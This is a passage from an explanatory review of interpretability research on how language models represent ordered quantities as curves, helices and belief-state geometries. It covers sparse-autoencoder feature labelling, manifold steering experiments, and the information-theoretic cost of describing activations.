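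In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curve affects line breaking in Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting the curve's top three components at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-break errors, whereas deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained a small set of extra weights to pull the layer-5 activations towards a perfect helix, without training on the line breaks themselves. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

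A further test complicates this apparently strong evidence that the helix controls the behaviour. When Todd and colleagues copied just the cleaned-up helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only slightly, to 12.9. Training towards the helix must have changed something else that mattered. The original curve is necessary for good line breaks, but its imperfections don't seem to be the main cause of the errors.

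Similar curves help with other kinds of counting. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a set length ending in a given word. Three attention heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached. In a second task, the model read several random strings of equal length. The target length and the current position lay on two curves, which the heads aligned so that each position best matched the target length equal to it. The curves in Haiku are arranged in essentially the same way and show the same ringing.

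The second task didn't include the target length, so the model had to infer it from the earlier strings. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of those strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. The same heads were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width to see when such a curve forms. The model's predictions abruptly became accurate as the curve appeared. Deleting the count's subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape. The accompanying changes in the attention weights were low-rank, meaning confined to a few directions. The timing suggests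 that the model learns to use this curve as it forms, whereas GPT-2's weekday circle seems to be a by-product.

### Even or logarithmic spacing

On the number helix, the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 91 to 92, but human judgements suggest a different spacing. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes experiments in which people compared 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9. Psychologists explain this with a logarithmic mental number line, on which distance depends on ratios, so 1 is as far from 2 as 50 is from 100.

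AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, examined how six models space numbers. They projected activations for numbers near successive powers of ten onto one dimension and estimated the factor by which the gaps grew. Even spacing would give a factor of 10 and logarithmic spacing a factor of 1. The estimates depended on the projection method. They ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 with PCA, and from 1.15 to 14.87 with partial least squares, which looks for directions that track the numbers themselves.

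Token length may also explain some of the compression, because larger numbers often take more tokens. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings with matching token lengths. For Pythia 2.8B, PCA gave almost the same factor for letters (0.53) as for numbers (0.54).

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found more consistent evidence of logarithmic spacing by comparing the distances between all pairs of values. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing for numbers, durations and physical distances in all 16 later layers. For numbers in Llama's best layers, logarithmic spacing had an R² of 0.83–0.88, compared with 0.14–0.32 for even spacing. Magnitude explained much more of the pattern than digit count did. Cacioli argues that linear probes still work because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight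 over short ranges.

One possible cause is that small numbers are much more common in text, so a model with limited capacity benefits from giving them more room. The evidence is only correlational. Haiku's character-counting features show a related pattern, with those for later positions in a line covering wider ranges.

These results don't rule out the helix. Of the 16 numbers above ten in Cacioli's test, 15 were multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The test could hardly have detected those circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distances between the representations of numbers up to 99 grow less than proportionally to the numerical difference. Either logarithmic spacing or the circle with period 100 would produce this pattern. A model could also represent both compressed magnitude and repeating digits.

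Logarithmic spacing also didn't guarantee that the models could compare magnitudes. When Cacioli asked which of two durations or distances was larger, both models answered at chance, but the questions mixed units, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the magnitudes. For numbers, changing Llama's activations along a magnitude direction at layer 5 affected its answers about four times as much as changing them along random directions, though the shift was only 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the magnitude direction had barely more effect than a random one.

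## What happens to a curve when it is cut into labelled features

Most studies of circles and helices began with a known concept, such as the months, and looked for its shape. To describe an activation without knowing what it contains, researchers often train an SAE and give a verbal label to each of its dictionary directions, called SAE features. Each active feature has an activation strength, the number that multiplies its direction in the SAE's sum. Together, the labels of the active features roughly describe the activation.

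A language model usually writes the label. Researchers show it the passages on which a feature is strongest and ask what the passages have in common. They can check the label by having a model use it to predict the feature's strength on new passages. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, so researchers have to validate any interpretation separately.

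Each label describes one feature on its own. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, gives two examples from a temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates that the two features belong to the same curve or that other features lie between them. The order of features in the dictionary is arbitrary, so it doesn't indicate this either.

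### Spanning a curve or tiling it

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold globally, with a few directions that span the whole shape and act as its coordinates, or it can tile the manifold locally, with many directions that each cover one stretch. Global capture requires one small group of directions, S, that reconstructs every point x on the manifold to within a small error ε:

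‖ x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the directions in S

Here each d is a direction and each z is its strength. The number of directions in the group cannot exceed the number of dimensions of the flat space around the shape, which is two for a circle and three for a simple helix.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that an SAE dictionary captures a manifold in a k-dimensional space if it meets three conditions:

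- It contains k directions that span exactly that space.
- The cosine similarity between any two of its directions is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately.

The limit on similarity between directions is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve that needs six dimensions. A dictionary that tiles a curve finely exceeds this limit because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. The theorem also assumes an idealised method for choosing the strengths, which a trained SAE may not match.

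The sparsity penalty can favour tiling, as with the weekday circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. With four directions at right angles, a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 on each, so the penalty is 1.41. With ten evenly spaced directions, the penalty is never more than 1.05. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, 2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of directions tiled it.

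An SAE that tiles a common manifold with many directions could have fewer left for rare concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million directions captured only 3 million features because most of the other directions went to a single common manifold. However, when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss levelled off early. The weekday circle also varies in this way, as it is more like a cone than a flat ring. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is typical of real models.

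### What existing SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data, where each point was a sum of four shapes out of 48, including circles, spheres and helices. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest directions for each point. The SAEs captured the shapes best when k was about four. With smaller k, they shattered the shapes, assigning different regions to nearly separate sets of directions. With larger k, they used many redundant directions for each point, and the sets for different regions overlapped heavily, which the researchers call dilution.

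Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each. The designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active directions low. The standard design penalises the total strength of the active directions, TopK fixes their number for each activation, and BatchTopK fixes their average number. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They analysed only SAEs that recovered more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

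For each known manifold, such as days, colours or temperatures, researchers added SAE directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The gains continued well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions in the shape, which is about where they would have stopped if the SAEs had captured the manifold. This indicates dilution. The result is an average over manifolds and SAE designs, so some designs may have come closer to capturing particular shapes.

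TopK SAEs divide the weekday circle by angle, while the standard design divides it along straight lines. Feature directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed much better when the researchers compared only feature strengths for points on one manifold. The manifold's shape therefore seems to be more stable than the features that divide it.

### A curve of 100 positions

Take the circle with period 100 from the number helix and give it a radius of 1. The positions 0 to 99 then lie 3.6° apart. Suppose that an SAE tiles the circle with ten features labelled "0–9", "10–19" and so on, each pointing at the middle of its range. Neighbouring directions are 36° apart, and the SAE can rebuild any position from the nearest two. For a position t degrees past one direction on the way to the next, their strengths are

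sin(36° − t) / sin 36° and sin t / sin 36°

Position 37 lies 9° past the middle of "30–39", so "30–39" has a strength of 0.77 and "40–49" has a strength of 0.27.

A reader who knows only the strongest feature's label can narrow the position down to ten possibilities. Knowing both labels and which feature is stronger narrows it down to five, positions 35 to 39. A reader who also knows the strengths can identify the position exactly, given a key that matches strengths to positions. Strengths rounded to one decimal place are enough, since they are 0.9 and 0.2 for position 36, 0.8 and 0.3 for 37, and 0.7 and 0.4 for 38.

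Readers can put the labelled ranges in order because they already know the order of numbers. That order is misleading at the ends, because "90–99" and "0–9" are neighbours on the circle. For an unfamiliar concept, the labels might suggest no order at all. Feature strengths collected from many activations do reveal the order, since each feature is only ever active together with its two neighbours.

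Distances also require the angles between the directions. If two positions differ by Δzᵢ in the strength of feature i, the squared distance between them is

Σ Δzᵢ Δzⱼ cos θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between directions i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each feature with itself. A reader who treats the ten features as unrelated, with all directions at right angles, gets the wrong distances from position 37:

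| Position | Distance if all directions are at right angles | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 57 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 67 | 1.16 | 1.62 |
| 77 | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| 87 | 1.16 | 2.00 |

The reader cannot tell that 87 is on the opposite side of the circle, because everything from 57 onwards appears equally far away. The correct angles fix this, but locating the circle in activation space requires the coordinates of the directions.

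| What the reader has | Value | Similarity structure | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the active features | to within five or ten positions | only what the labels suggest | not given |
| Labels and strengths | exact | order, but not distances | not given |
| Labels, strengths and angles | exact | exact | not given |
| Labels, strengths and the directions themselves | exact | exact | exact |

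Bhalla and colleagues made a similar comparison for days and colours, using three features for each. Plotting the feature strengths as coordinates reproduced the shapes less faithfully than projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three feature directions. But the projection has an advantage because it uses the full activations, including details the SAE may have lost.

### Recovering the shape from the pieces

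Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping directions with high cosine similarity. This method would also work in the example, where neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.81. It can fail when an SAE captures a shape globally, because the directions that span the shape may be at right angles to each other. In a small test, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity did not separate the three concepts, but two measures based on which features are active together did.

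One of the two successful measures comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature i gets a value sᵢ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the model assigns each combination a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The h terms account for how often each feature is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Directions that jointly span a shape should have positive couplings, and tiles that cover separate stretches should have negative ones, so grouping features with strong couplings of either sign can find both kinds of group. In Llama, the method recovered the shapes for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

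Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround, because many features respond to more than one concept and blur the groups. Goodfire likewise doubts that processing SAE features after training is the most efficient approach, and its researchers have since developed an alternative. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with small blocks of directions. An activation becomes a sum of a few active blocks, each with its own short vector of coordinates. The vector's length indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates indicate where on the shape the activation lies. On artificial shapes, single blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

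Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test with 64 straight and 64 curved features. They measured how well each method recovered a feature's contribution, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE directions grouped after training (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
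| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovers much of the shape but works less well when concepts occur together, as they often do in text. The blocks also sometimes split a curved shape between two of them. Both papers used vision models for their tests on real activations, so the advantage may not carry over to language models.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids SAE features altogether. The method, called the Manifold Probe, starts from activations x whose concept values z are known, such as the release years of songs. An ordinary linear probe would try to predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe also searches for functions of the year, f(z), that a linear probe can predict well, by minimising

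Σ ( f(z) − w·x − b )²

It requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out a constant, and penalises functions that wiggle too much. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A regression then finds the direction u that goes with each function, and together they give the curve:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

This method estimates the similarity structure and the embedding as well as the value. Modell fitted it to Llama 2 7B using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Rotating the five best functions to make each zero over most of the range produced features that roughly separated the decades. The choice of coordinates can therefore turn the same curve into something close to a set of labelled segments.

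Modell also added points from the curve to the activations for 1,400 works and asked the model for their release years. This made the target year more likely. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14 and absent from about layer 20 onward. The success rate depended heavily on the target year. The method's main limitation is that someone must choose the concept and collect labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models.

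### The case for labelled features

SAEs don't need such examples, and Goodfire considers them useful for decomposing activations, as long as researchers remember their limitations. The features may also be less arbitrary than the tiling account suggests. If larger SAEs only cut curves more finely, the broad features of smaller SAEs would disappear. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. The largest SAE had broad features such as "Food" alongside narrow ones such as "Hash browns". These results come from models that turn whole texts into vectors, and they pool all features, so the ones that tile curves could be among the other 30%.

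Labels can also be more informative in combination. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained had some features for the last digit of a year and others for the decade. If the labels were accurate, "1980s" and "years ending in 7" would identify 1987, and ten labels of each kind would be enough to distinguish a hundred years.

The amount of information lost to a coarser tiling depends on the task. If ten labels each cover ten of 100 positions, guessing the middle of the labelled range is off by 2.5 positions on average. In the "aluminum" example, a reader could tell from the label "40–49" that the line was nearly full, but not whether the word fitted. Gurnee and colleagues found a tiling of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where each feature responds to a range of positions in a line, much as place cells in the brain respond to a location.

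Fel and colleagues measured this kind of tolerance in the vision model DINOv3 by rounding its activations more and more coarsely. Image classification was almost unaffected as long as the rounded activations kept about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%.

The number of extra features a finer tiling needs depends on the shape. Halving the width of every tile doubles the number of features on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) compared 844 SAEs across all layers of two Gemma 2 models and found that the geometry of the activations helped predict how quickly errors fell as the dictionary grew.

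A fine tiling is also less useful for changing a model's behaviour than for describing its state. In the example, strengthening only the "40–49" feature would turn an activation at position 37 towards the forties but also push it off the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single SAE features often works poorly.

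## Whether the shapes are continuous and whether models compute with them

Every position on the circle of 100 numbers stands for a number. A ring drawn through the seven weekdays also has points between Monday and Tuesday, but these may not stand for anything. If an activation at 110° means "late on Wednesday", a report of "Wednesday" omits part of the value. But if the model treats everything near 103° as Wednesday, the extra 7° is noise and the report omits nothing.

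Any two activations have a point halfway between them, whatever they represent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of moving step by step from a model's representation of love to its representation of Gödel. According to the paper, an intermediate point becomes relevant if it lies in a stable region, takes part in later computation, changes the output systematically or responds consistently to steering. For weekdays, the case for a continuous ring needs evidence both that ordinary text sometimes produces activations between the days and that moving an activation there has an intermediate effect.

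### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate effects in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day is four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages.

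They also drew a curve through the model's outputs, treating each list of answer probabilities as a point. The distance between two lists p and q was

d = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

This distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no possible answer. A list that splits the probability evenly between Friday and Saturday is 0.54 away from one that gives it all to Friday. The outputs for the seven days also formed a circle, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

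The researchers then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. The probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday when they steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday. When they steered in straight lines, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table shows how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve, and how far steering took the outputs from that curve.

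| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weak evidence of continuity because they compare only the averages for whole days, months, letters and ages. If the days are spaced fairly evenly around both loops, their order alone is enough to produce a correlation near 1.

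Steering does test the points in between, and steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal than steering in a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce each point on the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

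However, according to the summary by Goodfire, whose researchers led the work, a step along the output curve moves probability from one weekday to its neighbour. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, the model is divided between those two answers rather than representing a day in between. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activations translate fairly directly into answer probabilities.

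### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim drew the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the change. They changed the activation at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the full stop. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly. They found the same difference between layers with the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Smooth steering near the output therefore does not imply a continuous representation in earlier layers.

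The researchers also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change to the layer-2 activation x alters the layer-28 activation y:

sensitivity = √( Σ (∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ)² )

Earlier studies had found that ordinary inputs tend to produce activations in regions of low sensitivity. Around the weekday ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes.

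This pattern is clearer for changes along the ring than for changes in all directions together. For changes along the ring, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.71 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, Mistral 7B 6.68 times and GPT-2 XL 1.34 times. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Much of the effect on the output came from the words for the days, though seven peaks remained after the researchers excluded those words. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

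Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, so Gupta and colleagues also tested whether times of day could fill the gaps between weekdays. They combined 22 clock times with each weekday and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. The shifts within the plane were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

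The model also barely used these shifts. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along a direction off the ring that separated late times from early ones made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

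The other candidate was uncertainty, which the researchers tested with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the confidence in each day. As the split became more even, activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. If uncertainty had moved them around the ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would have looked like Tuesday. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius at full confidence to 0.43 at an even split, while the angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. For neighbouring days, the spokes were too close together to separate the two groups of activations cleanly.

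In ordinary text, weekday activations form seven separate clusters once the effect of the preceding text is subtracted. The researchers took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the gaps between days appeared to be full. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and found that the preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the spread to 0.23. This correction isn't possible for a probe that receives only one activation, so the probe might place that activation between two days because of the surrounding text.

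The clusters alone are not surprising, because each excerpt ended in one of seven words. The results for time and uncertainty are better evidence of discreteness, since either could have produced points between the clusters. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete, and they have not yet tested concepts such as colour. For weekdays, though, a report like "probably Monday" may leave out little of what the ring represents, because the angle identifies the day and the distance from the centre varies with confidence.

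A model can arrange states in a ring even when no states exist between them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. The active direction could change only to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. A small transformer trained on these texts arranged the eight states, one for each direction, in a circle. Of all 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best, although the circle explained only 38% of the variation between the states. The true order had no such advantage in a second transformer, trained on texts where the direction could change to any of the other seven. As with the months in Karkada and colleagues, the pattern of the text was enough to produce the shape.

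### How Llama adds months

A model could still calculate with seven or twelve separate states. For example, it could find the month six months after August by rotating August halfway around the circle to February. According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B instead computes six + August as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

Their evidence comes from patching, or copying part of an activation from one run of a model into another. They trained a method to find a small group of directions that carries one variable, such as the starting month. Copying that variable from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. At the last token of the prompt, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80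 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. The model had evidently combined the two inputs at this step, yet the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22–25.

Two further experiments identified the form of the intermediate result:

- **From addition to months.** Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question should make the model answer February. At layer 18, such swaps gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was similar to the model's normal accuracy.
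- **From months to addition.** Copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both, the expected number appeared in over 60% of trials, and the model never answered with a month.

The second experiment is hard to explain with a circle of months. On such a circle, 3 and 15 are both March, but the patched model distinguished them. Patching also showed that for month questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of trials. In those trials, the error came from converting the sum to a month.

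The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like the circles of the number helix.

These neurons may also help explain how a model adds angles, which requires it to multiply coordinates. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation h:

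output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. In calendar problems, about 17 of the neurons read the starting value with one list and the interval with the other, so each neuron's product combines the two. In ordinary addition, all 28 read both numbers with both lists, so it is unclear how closely they follow the trigonometric formula.

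Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and did not work out how it converts the sum to a month. To steer calendar answers with the number circles, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size.

The calendar circle matters to the calculation, since changing the starting day on it changes the answer. Tiblias and colleagues also found that adding noise to the directions for dates lowers accuracy, but this is weaker evidence, because noise destroys the information about a date whatever shape the dates form. In Llama, the circle seems to supply the starting month, and the addition uses different circles. When Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, by contrast, its attention heads align two curves to compare the count with the line width.

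### Beliefs and averages

There are seven days of the week, but the probability that today is Monday can be anything from 0 to 1. A model that represents such probabilities could use the points between those for the seven days.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this with hidden Markov models, which produce tokens while moving between states that an observer cannot see. One of them repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit they see is 1. It was either the regular 1, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability of 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that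 the regular 0 does. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the digit after it must be 0.

This list of probabilities is a belief state. With three states, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. After the first 1, the observer's belief lies on an edge of the triangle, and after the second it is at a corner. The general rule for updating a belief state η is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

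where T contains the probabilities of producing the observed token and moving from each state to each other state.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle, and a linear probe recovered this fractal from the activations. When they paired activations with the wrong belief states, the pattern collapsed to the centre. In another process, different belief states often predict the same next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover the belief states in this process.

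These transformers had learned only the process being tested. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six ordinary language models by giving them 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83–0.99. The researchers then changed the activations at the last ten positions to match different belief states. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions to those implied by the new states, whereas inserting a random belief state did not. However, a belief state also determines the next letter's probabilities, so the effect might come from that information alone. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models could predict well.

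In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions followed roughly the same distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the distribution's mean varied from 300 to 700, and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

To test the first curve, the researchers started from lists with a mean of 300 and steered towards a mean of 500. When they steered in a straight line towards the activations for 700, the predicted numbers reached an average of 500 but became much more spread out. Along the curve, the average rose while the spread stayed close to the original 100. The researchers had fitted the curve to means at intervals of 50, so it already passed through the activations for 500. The evidence for intermediate values therefore comes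 from the path between the fitted points, where the outputs also kept roughly the right spread.

When the mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model did not simply move along this curve. The average of its predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A report that gave only the average would leave out this temporary uncertainty.

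Two results from visual models also support continuity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve that represents the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes image sequences that change gradually from yellow to orange to red, or from a standing man to a lying one. Models that process both images and text placed the intermediate images between the two ends in their representations. Training on language apparently did not force these representations into separate categories to match the available words.

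Evidence from natural-looking text is weaker. In Jerpelea's experiment, a probe recovered the transformer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for belief states without knowing what they might represent. In five of 13 groups of SAE features that seemed to form a triangle or a similar shape, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three random groups. One of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person, also responded to steering, but its score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36.

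### Which shapes carry intermediate values

The best evidence for meaningful intermediate points comes from belief states and inferred averages. The weekday ring has been tested most directly, and the evidence there is mostly negative. For the other curves, researchers have tested only whole values or steered the model only near its output.

| Shape | Inputs between the labelled points | Effect of steering between them |
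|---|---|---|
| Weekday ring | None found, apart from small shifts due to context | Sudden changes from early layers, a mix of two answers near the output |
| Curves for months, letters and ages | Not tested | A mix of neighbouring answers near the output |
| Number helix | Not tested, whole numbers only | Not tested, whole numbers only |
| Character-count curve | None possible, since counts are whole numbers | Not tested, whole counts only |
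| Curve for an inferred average | Not tested directly, since the fitted averages were 50 apart | An intermediate average with a similar spread |
| Belief states | Many | Predictions that match the chosen probabilities |

The model can tell 42 characters from 43 and uses the difference, so the character-count curve is useful to it even though there are no half-characters. A word such as "Wednesday" can name a whole state on the weekday ring, but a full report of a belief state needs more detail. It takes two numbers to specify the probabilities of three states and seven to specify those of eight.

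## How much of a geometric state words can carry

Whether a sentence can specify a position on a curve or a belief state depends on how many possibilities it must distinguish. Picking out one of N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| What the report states | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 7 | 2.8 |
| Position in a line of 150 characters | 150 | 7.2 |
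| Angle to the nearest degree | 360 | 8.5 |
| Probabilities of eight states, in whole percentages | 26 billion | 34.6 |

Three digits can distinguish 1,000 values, which is about 10 bits and enough for any single coordinate in the table. The eight probabilities fit into one sentence.

The same units can measure what a report leaves out. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, define the richness of a state X as its entropy H(X), the average number of bits needed to specify it. The loss in a report Y is the number of bits still missing once the listener has the report:

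H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the information that the state and the report share. If every whole-degree angle on the weekday circle is equally likely, specifying one takes 8.5 bits. The word "Wednesday" supplies 2.8 bits, leaving the 5.7 needed to pick one of the about 51 degrees nearest to Wednesday. Llama's weekday ring has seven separate states, so those 5.7 bits may be mostly noise there.

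### The cost of a whole activation

An activation with 4,000 coordinates, each stored in 16 bits, contains at most 64,000 bits. Someone could write it out exactly in 16,000 characters of hexadecimal code, but nobody would call that a description. An approximate report can be much shorter, and rate-distortion theory gives the minimum length for a given error. For a normally distributed (Gaussian) quantity with variance σ² and an average squared error of D, the minimum number of bits is

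R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − D/σ², so this is the same as

R = ½ log₂( 1/(1 − FVE) )

At an FVE of 0.75, a quarter of the variance remains as error, and describing each dimension takes ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. Each further bit per dimension divides the error by four. The totals below assume 4,000 independent dimensions with equal variance.

| FVE | Bits per dimension | Bits for 4,000 dimensions |
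|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | 1.66 | 6,600 |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 13,300 |

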